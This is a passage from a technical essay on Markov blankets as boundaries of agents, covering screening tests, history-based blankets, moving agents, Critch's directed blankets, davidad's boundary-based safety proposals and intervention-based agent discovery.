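Pearson then asked how much of the surroundings an observer would have to know. The new conditioning set contained the flux and three averages each of u and v from a band around the spot. The exterior variable came from a ring beyond the band, so the two did not overlap. As a control, Pearson repeated the test on disks of the same size that contained no spot.

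| Dependence (nats) by width of band (grid points) | 0 (flux only) | 8 | 16 | 24 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Disks without a spot | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

The negative values are estimation noise, since the true quantity cannot be negative. A band about one radius thick screens a spot from everything measured beyond it. But a wider band also moves the exterior ring further away, and most of the linear dependence given the flux lies within about one radius, so some of the fall may come from distance rather than conditioning.

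Avoiding overlap matters because any boundary can appear to screen off the outside if it includes enough of it. In an earlier version of the test, Pearson conditioned on u in seven rings inside the exterior region, and the dependence fell from 0.134 to 0.001 nats. But the rings largely determined the exterior variable, and conditioning on a noisy copy of that variable lowered the dependence nearly as much.

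Pearson considers the thick band an approximate Markov blanket, since less than 0.01 nats remain, and accepts that this agrees with the reply that locally coupled systems have blankets of some thickness. But empty regions also have such blankets, and need a band of only 16 points. The screening is a property of diffusion, and the spots differ only in that their influence reaches about 8 points further. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, which looks for blankets that move, does not settle whether the band is an approximate blanket either, because its method assumes that the underlying dynamics have blankets.

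A well-behaved free energy does not identify an agent either. Pearson calculated one for the spots by treating the exterior as the hidden state, the flux as the observation and the interior as the source of the guess. It rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as it might in an organism that maintains itself. But a simple measure of how far a spot's profile departed from the average profile followed almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93 when averaged over 689 divisions. The chemical equations do not include the guess, and anyone can calculate this free energy whether or not a spot infers anything.

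## Conditioning on histories instead of single moments

In the previous section, b's present value failed to screen off x from y because both still depended on b's earlier values. An obvious remedy is to condition on those earlier values too. We then test whether the histories of the inside and the outside are independent given the history of the boundary. This requires a probability distribution over histories, but not a steady state. It works exactly for some boundaries but makes the problem worse for others.

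### The linear example with its history

In that example, b drives x and y, which both decay at rate 1 and have independent noise. Let z be a weighted average of b's past, in which the value from u time units ago has weight e^(−u). Then:

x = kz + accumulated noise of x

y = kz + accumulated noise of y

Anyone who knows the whole history of b also knows z. The only remaining uncertainty about x and y is their own noise, so their partial correlation is exactly zero for every k.

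Suppose an analyst knows b only for the last T time units. With k = 2, the partial correlation is e^(−2T) / (1 + e^(−2T)):

| Length of history known | Correlation of x and y given that history | Conditional mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (present value only) | 0.50 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.0002 |

Sakthivadivel (2026), in *The nonequilibrium statistical mechanics of Markov interacting particles*, explains in general why x and y can be independent given the boundary's history but dependent given only its present value. Each history of the boundary gives an expected value for x and another for y. The covariance that remains given the present value is the covariance of these two expectations across all the histories that end at that value. If b is 1 now, for example, it may have fallen from 3 or risen from −1. The expected values of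 x and y are both high after the first history and both low after the second.

### When histories factorise

The general result is easiest to derive in discrete time. Let e be the outside and m the inside, and divide the boundary into a sensory variable s and an active variable a. At each step:

- the next values of e and s depend on the current e, s and a
- the next values of a and m depend on the current m, s and a

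The inside therefore has no direct effect on s, and the outside has no direct effect on a. Suppose also that the noise in e and s is independent of the noise in a and m. The probability of a complete history is then:

P(start) × ∏ P(next e, s | e, s, a) × ∏ P(next a, m | m, s, a)

Each product runs over all the steps. When the whole history of s and a is fixed, the first product depends only on e's history and the second only on m's. If the starting values of e and m are independent given those of s and a, P(start) also factors into a function of e and a function of m. The whole expression is then a function of e's history times a function of m's history, so the two histories are independent given the boundary's history.

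The argument does not require linear equations, a steady state or detailed balance. Sakthivadivel proves a similar theorem for continuous time.

Without the condition on noise, x and y can stay dependent given b's whole history. In the linear example, they keep a correlation of 0.3 if their noise terms have that correlation. An unobserved common cause has the same effect unless the boundary's history accounts for its influence.

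The condition on the start is more awkward, because it requires a single-moment blanket at the first step. This hardly matters in the linear example, where the starting values of x and y soon stop having much effect, but it matters in a system with lasting memory. Suppose food lies to the left or right with equal probability and never moves. A sensor reports the side once, with accuracy 0.9, and then goes blank. The inside stores the report, with a 10% chance of error. The inside and the food's position then have 0.222 nats of mutual information, which the sensor's full history screens off completely but its current blank state doesn't reduce at all. If the recorded history begins after the report, all 0.222 nats remain, however long the record runs.

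In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) object that single-moment blankets can't account for some memories, a problem they credit Nathaniel Virgo with noticing. Under such a blanket, the inside can never contain more information about the outside than the boundary's present state does. This rules out old memories that are neither caused by current sensations nor expressed in current actions.

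### Boundaries that both sides drive

The division into sensory and active variables is essential. Let x and y be independent processes that decay at rate 1 with the same noise as before, and suppose both of them drive b but b drives neither:

rate of change of b = kx + ky − b + noise

Here b is a collider. With k = 2, the correlation between x and y is zero without conditioning, −0.25 given b's present value, and −0.33 given b's whole history. The history gives a better estimate of the sum x + y, so a high x is stronger evidence of a low y. For complete histories, the conditional mutual information grows by about 0.24 nats per time unit, so a longer record makes the failure larger.

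In Sakthivadivel's equations, the dependence arises because the log-probability of b's history contains the square of the total push from x and y. Squaring that sum produces a term in x times y, which cannot be written as a function of x plus a function of y. The term does not arise when x and y push separate boundary variables with independent noise.

In the symmetric system from the previous section, x and y each affect b as strongly as b affects them. At k = 0.5, b's present value screens off x from y exactly because the system has detailed balance, but x and y have a correlation of −0.053 given b's whole history. In the one-way system, which lacks detailed balance, b's history screens off x from y but its present value does not. Sakthivadivel proves that screening by histories neither implies detailed balance nor follows from it. Since a system can have a blanket for moments without having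 one for histories, or the reverse, an analyst who reports a blanket should say which kind it is.

Making the boundary two layers thick can solve the collider problem. In a wall where heat passes only between neighbouring layers, both sides directly warm a single-layer boundary, but with two layers, the outside directly warms only the outer layer and the inside only the inner one. The outer layer then counts as a sensory variable and the inner layer as an active one, and their joint history screens off the inside from the outside exactly if the conditions on noise and the starting state hold. An ordinary wall can therefore pass the test, but this is not evidence that it perceives or acts, because "sensory" and "active" here describe only directions of influence.

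### Published versions

#### The path-based free energy principle

In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and colleagues derive the independence of internal and external paths from sparse coupling, without using the steady state. Their equations divide the boundary into sensory and active variables, as the discrete-time argument above does. But their summary says that the paths are independent if and only if internal and external states do not directly affect each other. The collider example meets this condition, yet its histories are dependent, so the result needs the full equations.

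They also condition on the initial states of all the variables, so no blanket is needed at the start, but this makes any memory the inside already holds part of what the analyst knows. In the food example, a record that begins after the report would pass this test, because conditioning on the stored report removes all uncertainty about the inside.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* goes further and lets both sides drive the same boundary variable. It argues that a known boundary path acts as a known driving force on two independent subsystems. This is correct if an experimenter imposes the path, but if the analyst only observes it, the path is also evidence about whatever drove it. The symmetric system fits the paper's equations, yet b's history does not screen off x from y.

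*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) defines a "particle", its term for a system with a boundary, partly by the independence of paths. It describes a path by its position, velocity, acceleration and higher derivatives at one moment. These derivatives exist only if the random fluctuations are smooth, unlike the memoryless noise in the linear example. The paper's equations for the derivatives are exact for linear systems but accurate only over short times for nonlinear ones.

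Much of the paper's account of inference concerns "conservative" particles, which are large enough for random fluctuations to be negligible, so they always follow their most likely path. But if the inside of a particle has no noise, its initial state and the boundary's path determine its path. Given those two, the inside is automatically independent of the outside, so this independence is not evidence of a boundary in conservative particles.

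#### Time-unrolled blankets

Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, distinguish time-synchronous blankets, which use present values, from time-unrolled ones, which use histories. They argue that we rarely have reason to expect the inside and outside to be independent given the present sensory and active states, and often have reason to expect them to be dependent. Under mild assumptions, however, the two are independent given the history of those states. The assumptions are mild for systems with separate sensors and actuators, but less so for a physical surface that both sides push on.

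#### Causal blankets

Friston's versions begin with sensory and active variables. Rosas and colleagues begin with a system divided into two parts, X and Y, and derive these variables from data. Their active variable is the simplest summary of X's past that, combined with Y's past, predicts Y's next value as well as the full pasts of both parts do. The sensory variable is the corresponding summary of Y's past. Together they form the causal blanket.

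To find the active variable, we group the pasts of X that give the same predictions for Y. Suppose X is 0, 1, 2 or 3, drawn afresh at each step, and Y's next value is 1 with probability 0.9 if X is odd and 0.1 if X is even. Pasts of X that end in 1 or 3 give the same predictions, as do pasts that end in 0 or 2, so the active variable is whether X is odd. Since Y has no effect on X, the sensory variable is constant.

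Rosas and colleagues prove that every division of a system into two parts, X and Y, has a causal blanket that is unique up to relabelling, so the existence of a blanket is no evidence that the division is sensible. The blanket may or may not screen X from Y. They state that it does if the next values of X and Y are independent given the joint past. Suppose that a single fair coin flip sets the next value of both parts at each step. Neither part's past helps to predict the other, so the blanket is empty, but the two histories are identical and their mutual information grows by 0.693 nats at every step. Rosas and colleagues use this leftover dependence to measure how poorly a system fits a description in terms of perception and action. They note that slow sampling can also produce it.

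The result also needs a condition on the starting values. The section on time series described two series that copy each other's previous value. Each series' past determines its next value, so the causal blanket is empty and the next values are trivially independent given the past. But if two coin flips set the starting values, either series reveals both flips, so the two histories have 1.386 nats of mutual information.

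### The costs of using histories

Long histories divide the data too finely, just as large blankets do. Even one binary boundary variable has more than a billion possible histories over 30 steps. For continuous variables, Pearson notes that nonparametric estimates of mutual information become much worse as the number of dimensions rises.

Gaps in the record also weaken the screening. In the one-way example with k = 2, conditioning on b sampled once per time unit leaves a correlation of 0.22 between x and y, however far back the record goes. Sampling ten times per unit reduces this to 0.003.

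If the analyst knows the dynamics, a short summary can replace the history. In the linear example, conditioning on the single number z makes x and y exactly independent. But this requires knowing how fast x decays. If the analyst wrongly assumed a decay rate of 2 and weighted b's past accordingly, a correlation of 0.13 would remain between x and y. A leftover dependence could therefore come from a leak in the boundary, gaps in the record or a poor summary.

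Too little noise causes the opposite error, because b's history could then determine x, as in the coupled logistic maps. Conditioning on that history would make x trivially independent of every other variable. The analyst should first rule out that b's history determines x.

The analyst must also supply part of the boundary in advance. The factorisation result requires knowing which boundary variables each side drives, which can't be determined from conditional independence alone. With causal blankets, the analyst doesn't have to choose sensory and active variables but must still divide the system in two. Rosas and colleagues also warn that when some variables are unobserved, a causal blanket shows only what helps prediction, as in Granger's test, not what would happen under an intervention.

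### Tests on simulated systems

The negative results of Aguilera and colleagues and of Pearson concern single moments, so they do not settle whether conditioning on histories would screen off the interior. Pearson acknowledges that a blanket may more naturally concern history, but repeating the chemical-spot test with histories would give results that are hard to interpret. Conditioning on a longer record of the flux could strengthen the collider effect, and because the model is deterministic, a sufficiently detailed record might screen off the interior automatically.

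The algorithm in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* uses paths. In simulations, it correctly labelled the components of a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, the Lorenz attractor and a cell. These results suggest that it can recover objects that people already recognise. The simulations do not test whether the boundaries screen off the inside from the outside, because the algorithm assumes that they do.

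## Drawing a boundary around an agent that moves

To condition on a boundary's history, an analyst must know which variables make up the boundary at each moment. This is hard if the agent moves, because a variable that describes its skin now may describe empty air a moment later.

### The argument against fixed blankets

The alignment researcher Sam Eisenstat argued that Markov blankets cannot mark the boundary of a moving agent, and Abram Demski published the argument in 2023. Suppose each node in a causal graph describes a small region of space at one time. A Markov blanket and the inside it encloses are both fixed sets of these nodes. But an agent's path usually depends on what it meets, so the nodes it occupies vary from case to case.

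*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* gives the example of a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions. Similarly, suppose an agent starts in the middle, and a signal then sends it left or right with equal probability:

| Nodes inside the blanket | After a left signal | After a right signal |
|---|---|---|
| Middle at first | Agent missing after the move | Agent missing after the move |
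| Middle at first, then left | Exactly the agent | Air, with the agent missing |
| Middle at first, then left and right | Agent, plus air on the right | Agent, plus air on the left |

No row is right in both cases. After ten such moves the agent could be in any of 11 places, so a set certain to contain it would also include ten places where it is not. Observing which way the agent went does not help, because a Markov blanket is defined on the model before its variables are given values. If every value is known, every set is a blanket.

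The argument shows only that no fixed blanket encloses the agent alone. Every set of nodes in the graph still has a blanket. The argument does not apply to an agent that stays still or follows a predictable path.

An analyst could instead build a model with one node for the agent at each moment, wherever it is. Demski objected that anyone who can build this model has already identified the agent and does not need a Markov blanket to find it.

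### Boundaries made of derived variables

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow. A blanket can be any random variable that makes one group of variables independent of another, even if it is a complicated function of the physical state. One candidate is the temperature of the agent's skin, wherever the skin is.

To compare the two kinds of blanket, suppose the left and right sides each have an outer, a middle and an inner cell. The outer cell is warm or cold with equal probability, and the middle cell copies it. One step later, the inner cell copies one of the other two. If the agent is on that side, the middle cell is its skin and the inner cell is its interior, so the inner cell copies the middle one. If the agent is on the other side, all three cells are air, and the inner cell copies the outer one. Each copy has an independent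 0.1 probability of being wrong.

| Cells | Dependence between outer and inner (nats) | Dependence given the middle cell (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the left side | 0.288 | 0.043 |
| Whichever side the agent is on | 0.222 | 0 |

The left middle cell fails as a boundary because it is skin only half the time. Conditioning on the signal as well raises the remaining dependence to 0.073 nats, because the cell is air whenever the agent is on the right, which leaves 0.146 nats of dependence. Skin temperature, by contrast, screens off the interior exactly.

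The agent's location may also need to be part of the boundary. Suppose the agent remembers the signal perfectly but follows it only with probability 0.9. Its memory and the signal then have 0.693 nats of mutual information, and conditioning on skin temperature does not reduce this. Conditioning on the agent's location as well reduces it to 0.325 nats, and only a record of what the agent sensed would remove the rest.

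Demski pointed out that one can know skin temperature is part of a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Wentworth still thinks that agents' boundaries are basically Markov boundaries, but accepts that the simplest version of the idea doesn't account for where the agent is.

Allowing any function of the physical state also makes blankets too easy to find. A variable that copies the agent's whole interior screens off that interior from everything else. There are 2^1024 (about 10^308) binary functions of just ten binary variables, so a search needs some restriction on which functions are allowed.

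### What the retraction gives up

Demski withdrew the argument, saying it had needlessly assumed a neat relation between the blanket and a causal model. He reported that Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied by Wentworth's reply but thought it raised further questions.

Demski was mainly concerned about losing causal properties. If a blanket consists of nodes in a causal graph, the arrows show what enters and leaves. A random variable separated from the graph has no arrows, so talking about its inputs and outputs may no longer make sense.

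Suppose the air is warm on the left and cold on the right, and the agent is on the right with cold skin. An experimenter could warm the skin directly, which leaves the surrounding air cold, or move the agent to the left, where the air is warm too. "Set the skin to warm" is therefore as ambiguous as "set the level to 6" was for the bathtub.

One participant in the discussion suggested a fix based on causal abstraction. The analyst writes a high-level causal model and specifies how physical states and interventions translate into it. The translation is consistent if intervening on the physical model and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the high-level model.

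In the example, the high-level model is the chain surrounding air → skin → interior. Warming the middle cells on both sides translates to setting the skin to warm. In both models, the interior then becomes warm with probability 0.9 and the surrounding air does not change. Moving the agent to the warm side translates to setting the surrounding air to warm, and both models predict warm skin with probability 0.9. Warming only the left middle cell has no translation, because it affects the skin only if the agent is on the left. The analyst must either exclude this intervention or add the agent's location to the high-level model.

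Causal abstraction can therefore restore inputs and outputs, and it can be used to check a proposed boundary. But it doesn't find the agent, because the translation must already specify where the skin is in every physical state.

### Critch's directed Markov blankets

Critch's definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* already allows the boundary to move. The state of the world evolves as a Markov chain, and the analyst rewrites it as four variables: the viscera V (the interior), the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. Each variable is a function of the whole state and need not describe a fixed region of space. Together they must describe the whole state without overlap, so that every combination of their values corresponds to exactly one state of the world.

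With a prime for the next time step, the two kinds of leak are:

Infiltration = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E)

Critch combines each quantity over time, for example by taking the average or the maximum. If both results are zero, the environment affects the system only through P, and the viscera affect the environment only through A. Critch calls such a boundary directed because, unlike an ordinary Markov blanket, it separates inward from outward influence.

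In the temperature example, an analyst can describe the cells as "the agent's side" and "the other side", as long as the description also includes the agent's location. Either description has 128 possible states. If the skin is the passive boundary, the location is the active one, and the inner cells start cold, infiltration is zero in the step when the inner cells update. If V is instead always the left inner cell and P the left middle cell, infiltration is 0.080 nats. This is more than the 0.043 nats in the table because E now includes the agent's location as well as the outer cell.

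An agent that grows doesn't fit the definition exactly. Suppose an agent occupies either the first of three binary cells or the first two. Its interior has two states when it is small and four when it is large, six in all. The environment has four states when the agent is small and two when it is large, also six in all. Pairing every interior state with every environment state would give 36 combinations, but the world has only 16 states, eight for each size of the agent.

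Garrabrant praised the post but called the division into active and passive parts especially unrealistic, because both sides or neither may control some parts of a boundary. Critch suggested using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to decide which side controls each feature more. Garrabrant also objected to the single sequence of time steps, because he thinks screening should explain time itself.

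#### Decisions that preserve the boundary

Critch also requires that a living system make decisions that keep its boundary in place. A decision rule predicts V′ and A′ from V, A and P, without using E. One of Critch's measures of the rule's error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected loss in log-probability from using the rule instead of the true probabilities. The best possible rule's average error equals infiltration, because E is the only information the rule doesn't use. The system survives as a decision-maker as long as its rule describes it well.

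This requirement does not distinguish agents from other durable things, because a rock follows a simple rule and usually continues to do so. Critch's measures also depend on the chosen distribution over world states, and they score a proposed division but do not include a way to search for one.

### Proposed safety uses

Critch lists eight alignment problems that a theory of boundaries might help with, including containing an AI system, making it accept correction and limiting its side effects. Something can cross a boundary without violating it. For example, when two paramecia exchange DNA, each opens its boundary according to its own decision rule. Critch speculates that respect for boundaries could become a widely shared norm because information and causation, unlike individual preferences, mean the same thing to everyone.

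In the 2024 dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, David Dalrymple, known as davidad, says he wants to use the idea to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy or excluding them from cooperation. The rules would form part of his Open Agency Architecture, an AI safety plan with about £50 million of UK government funding. According to *boundaries for formalizing an mvp morality*, the plan would express most safety requirements in terms of violations of Markov blankets. The *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* includes the claim that this could work without AI systems valuing humans as ends in themselves.

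Davidad accepts that boundaries would not cover everything and that clean air and water, for example, would need separate rules. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* reports his view that the approach could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the blanket. Consent is another difficulty. Davidad gives the example of an overzealous protector of boundaries preventing surgery that a patient has agreed to. He hopes that Critch's idea of boundary protocols will solve this, but does not yet see how to work out the mathematics.

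Infiltration is also a poor measure of harm. A lie that someone hears can manipulate them without any infiltration, because it enters through the passive boundary. Harmless influences, however, may register as infiltration. A commenter on the dialogue asks how much of a toxin, or even of the carbon dioxide in someone's breath, would count as a violation.

To apply such rules, an AI system would first have to find people's boundaries. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* leaves this to causal discovery and cites work on a causal definition of agents, which DeepMind (2022) also described.

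#### Searching for blankets in unlabelled data

A post from December 2025, *unsupervised agent discovery*, tries to find agents in unlabeled simulated time series. Its program groups variables by mutual information and tests whether each group has a Markov blanket, allowing a small leak. If the test fails, the program forms fewer, larger groups and tries again. Once the groups pass, it classifies each group's variables as sensory, active or internal.

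The program quickly merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted. Several solar panels responding identically to the sun would also count as one agent. With too few samples, the program often misclassified variables that rarely changed. Because it responds to leaks by making the groups larger, it is biased towards finding large agents instead of concluding that there is no boundary.

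The program also groups raw variables, so it has Eisenstat's problem when an agent moves. The post suggests using invariants, quantities that stay with the agent as it moves, but the program does not yet find them. According to the post, the method cannot yet discover agents in real-world data.

### Dynamic Markov blanket detection

Friston's 2013 particle simulation recalculated the blanket at every time step to handle movement. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) objects that this gives no reason to regard successive blankets as belonging to the same thing, and no way to tell what happens when two blankets collide.

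Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead's algorithm in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* links the moments together. For a single object, it works as follows:

1. Give each observed element a label at each time: interior, boundary or environment. An element can change its label, but cannot pass directly between interior and environment.
2. Summarise each of the three groups by a few hidden variables. Their next values are linear functions of their present values plus noise, and the interior and environment variables cannot directly affect each other.
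3. Treat each measurement as a noisy linear function of the hidden variables for its current label. One label can have several such functions, so burned and unburned fuse can both count as environment.
4. Estimate the labels, the hidden variables and the model's constants in turn, using the latest estimates of the others, and repeat.
5. Run the procedure at least ten times and keep the result with the highest score, which rewards both a good fit and a simple model.

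In the temperature example, the left middle cell could be labelled boundary when the agent is on the left and environment when the agent is on the right, so the boundary doesn't need a fixed set of nodes. Beck and Ramstead also recognise that a blanket alone does not pick out an object, so they prefer the labels that give the simplest description of the whole system.

#### Results on four systems

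The first test was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass momentum to one another. An earlier method with fixed boundaries always found one object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the nearly stationary ones as the environment. Balls belonged to the boundary only when they briefly gained speed in a collision, so it was empty most of the time. In the second most common solution, the stationary balls were the boundary, and the moving balls were the object on one side and the environment on the other.

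The second test used 200 simulated flames travelling along a fuse. The algorithm labelled the flame as the object, with boundaries in front of and behind it, although the material in the flame was always changing. Some runs instead labelled the burned fuse as the object, but these had lower scores. The flame's position correlated most strongly with the environment's hidden variable, while the interior's variable mainly tracked heat release.

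The Lorenz system has only one moving point in this test. The algorithm labelled that point as object near one lobe of the attractor, environment near the other and boundary in between, so the labels describe phases of its motion rather than parts of a system.

The last test was Particle Lenia, a simulation in which particles attract and repel one another and can form a cell-like structure. With up to 11 objects allowed, the algorithm used five: an initial disordered state, two stages of the membrane and two stages of the nucleus. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept switching labels.

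#### What the algorithm assumes

The algorithm finds which elements belong to an object at each time, but assumes that the hidden variables have a blanket. The analyst also sets the maximum number of objects. A flame or a swinging ball can count as an object, so finding an agent would require a further test. Beck and Ramstead claim only that good labels help with prediction and compression, not that the objects have any special metaphysical status.

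They also warn that this version is unreliable for prediction. Its linear equations treat nonlinear effects as noise, and the probability that an element changes its label does not depend on the hidden variables. Without new observations, the labels soon become uninformative. The algorithm can therefore follow an agent that has gone left or right, but it does not model how the signal determined the direction, which is what made fixed blankets fail.

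### Agents as patterns

Another approach identifies an agent with a pattern in space and time instead of a set of variables. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) defines an entity as particular values at particular places and times. "Middle, then left" and "middle, then right" are therefore two entities, not two possible paths of one entity.

An entity acts if another entity could have occupied the same place in identical surroundings but differed at the next step. If the two then occupy different places, Biehl and Polani call this an extent action. If an agent always obeys a signal that is still outside it, identical surroundings always produce the same move, so the move is not an action. The signal can still count as a perception because it affects what the agent does next. If the agent has stored the signal and no trace of it remains in the surroundings,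 moving left or right is an action.

These definitions handle movement well, but they require a list of the patterns that count as entities. Biehl and Polani leave that choice to a separate criterion, so their method describes the behavior of agents that have already been identified.

Researchers can also recognise moving agents by their behaviour. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) found robust moving patterns in Lenia, a family of continuous cellular automata. The patterns sense and respond to their surroundings, although they consist of identical simple elements and the rules do not define a body, sensors or actuators. Such patterns would be a useful test for boundary methods, because the rules do not specify where an agent ends and its surroundings begin.

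### Whether there must be a single boundary

Bruineberg and colleagues also object that Markov blankets do not provide a single principled boundary between an agent and its environment. According to one published reply, a general theory of agency should not be expected to provide one, and relying on further assumptions to choose a boundary is not arbitrary. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) makes this boundary an explicit part of an experiment's specification, along with the scale of observation and the time over which effects are measured.

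This is reasonable when the purpose is explanation or prediction. The two divisions of Newton's cradle both describe how momentum passes along the row, and neither has to be the true one. But a rule against AI systems interfering with people's boundaries has to specify which boundaries it covers. The commenter who asked about toxins also notes that boundaries for property or communities depend on law and custom, and asks when a fetus or baby acquires a boundary of its own. If several boundaries screen equally well, a statistical test cannot settle such questions, and people have to decide which one the rule should protect.

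## Using interventions to find boundaries and agents

Statistical boundary tests depend on how the variables happen to vary. An experimenter can instead deliberately change variables outside a proposed boundary and see whether those inside respond. This works in some systems where conditional independence tests fail, but the experimenter must know what to change and how.

### Holding a boundary fixed

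An intervention test of a boundary has four steps:

1. Run the system and record the values of the boundary variables at every step.
2. Restart the system from the same state, but change something outside. At every step, override the boundary variables with their recorded values.
3. Compare the inside in the two runs. Any difference shows that an outside influence bypassed the boundary.
4. Repeat with other outside changes and other starting states, then swap the inside and the outside.

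A boundary is closed if no such change makes a difference. The definition contains no probabilities, so it applies to a deterministic system whose state is fully known. If the system is noisy, the experimenter must either replay the same noise in both runs or compare distributions over many runs.

In the coupled logistic maps, a variable w bypassed the boundary y and acted directly on the interior x. Conditional mutual information did not detect this leak because y's past determined x. An intervention can reveal it. If an experimenter starts from x = 0.4 and y = 0.2, replays y and raises w by 0.1, the next value of x is 0.002 lower than it would be with w unchanged.

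The test also works on rule 90 with a known starting state, where Critch's infiltration is always zero. If the experimenter holds only cell 0 and treats cells 1 to 4 as the inside, flipping cell 5 flips cell 4 one step later and cell 3 the step after. If the experimenter also holds cell 4, no outside change ever affects cells 1 to 3.

In rule 90, a flip spreads in the same way from every starting state. Under other rules, a flip can reveal a leak from some starting states but not others. For example, if a cell became 1 only when both its neighbours were 1, flipping cell 5 would affect cell 4 only if cell 3 was 1. The analyst therefore still has to choose which starting states to try, but doesn't have to assign them probabilities.

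Holding a variable also avoids the collider problem. In the linear example where x and y both drive b, x and y are dependent given b's observed history. If an experimenter imposes that history on b instead, changing x has no effect on y.

The test also gives a sensible answer for Kennaway's controller, whose output stays statistically dependent on the disturbance even given the current perception. Suppose an experimenter changes the disturbance but makes the perception repeat its recorded values. The output then repeats too, because it depends only on the perception's history, the fixed reference and the output's starting value. The perception is therefore a closed boundary against outside influences, as the causal structure suggests.

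### Every region has a closed boundary

Any block of three or more consecutive cells in rule 90 passes the test if its two end cells are treated as the boundary. A stretch of 100 cells contains 4,851 such blocks. They overlap and all follow the same rule, and nothing about them suggests an agent.

The same is true of any system in which each variable directly affects only its neighbours. If a closed layer of variables held fixed is thicker than the reach of a direct influence, it isolates whatever is inside. In Pearson's chemical model, holding both concentrations fixed throughout such a layer would isolate an empty patch just as well as a spot. The intervention test can show that a proposed boundary leaks, but passing the test is not evidence of agency.

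### Measuring influence across a chosen boundary

One response is to measure how strongly a region interacts with its surroundings. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, published in October 2026, proposes such measures as part of a framework for studying life and agency. The experimenter must specify the boundary beforehand.

A fair coin decides whether to flip one cell. In a deterministic system, the experimenter can run both versions and compare them. The coin and a later cell have 0.693 nats of mutual information if that cell differs between the runs, and zero if it doesn't. The coin supplies the only probability needed for a given starting state, so the experimenter does not have to estimate the information from samples. The framework then combines three averages:

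- Outward influence is the share of reachable outside cells, over all time steps, that change after a flip inside.
- Inward influence is the corresponding share of inside cells that change after a flip outside.
- Retention is the share of inside cells that still differ late in the run after a flip inside, while the experimenter holds the outside at its original values.

Coupling is retention multiplied by the sum of outward and inward influence. The study placed ten cells following one rule in a ring with 200 cells following another, and tested 2,000 pairs of rules. Coupling was above zero in 1,625 pairs and averaged 0.023. When all 210 cells followed rule 90, coupling was 0.123, more than five times that average, although the ten cells had no task or distinct identity. As a control, the study replaced every input across the boundary with its value from the original run, and the effects fell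 to zero.

The amount of influence also does not show what a system uses it for. Suppose a controller must match an unpredictable binary signal. Its sensor and actuator are each wrong 10% of the time and its internal channel 5%, so it succeeds 78.8% of the time. A second controller with the same error rates reverses every action, so it succeeds 21.2% of the time. Both have the same amount of information at every link and the same coupling of 0.758.

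The paper proves that some causal information is necessary for this kind of task. If a controller has an error rate of 21.2%, each link from signal to response must carry at least 0.18 nats of information. The proof assumes that no fixed response does better than chance and that the signal cannot reach the response by another route. A shell that protects an animal the same way against every threat violates the first assumption.

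The results also depend on the chosen boundary. For one pair of rules, widening the inner region from six cells to twenty changed the dominant influence from inward to outward. The added cells also switched to the inner region's rule, so the system changed along with the boundary. The paper suggests comparing results across many plausible boundaries of an unchanged system, but has not yet done so. It also notes that an inert region would give the same result under every boundary, so consistency alone would not identify an individual.

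### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, a criterion that arbitrary regions do not meet. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the available information. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would choose different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

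To make this testable, they give each ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on its causes. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9.

The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If an experimenter changes the mechanism that places the cheese, so that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that learns about the change over repeated trials will start going left, which shows that the mechanism behind its choice responds to the mechanism that places the cheese.

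The full procedure is:

1. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold all the others fixed and vary one. Draw an arrow if the other responds.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, find out whether the response serves a purpose. Suppose the mechanism of D responds to the mechanism of U. The arrow is "terminal" if D's mechanism still responds when U no longer affects anything else, but stops responding when D no longer affects anything.
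3. Label D a decision and U a utility, meaning something the agent values for itself. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

The mouse's policy also responds to how slippery the ice is. But if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would have no reason to adapt to the ice. Its position is therefore only a means of getting the cheese, and the procedure labels the cheese as the utility.

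#### The thermostat

Suppose a thermostat turns on a heater whenever the room is below 20°C, and someone replaces the heater with a cooler. At 18°C the thermostat turns the cooler on and leaves it on as the room gets colder. Its rule stayed the same when the effect of its action changed, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent.

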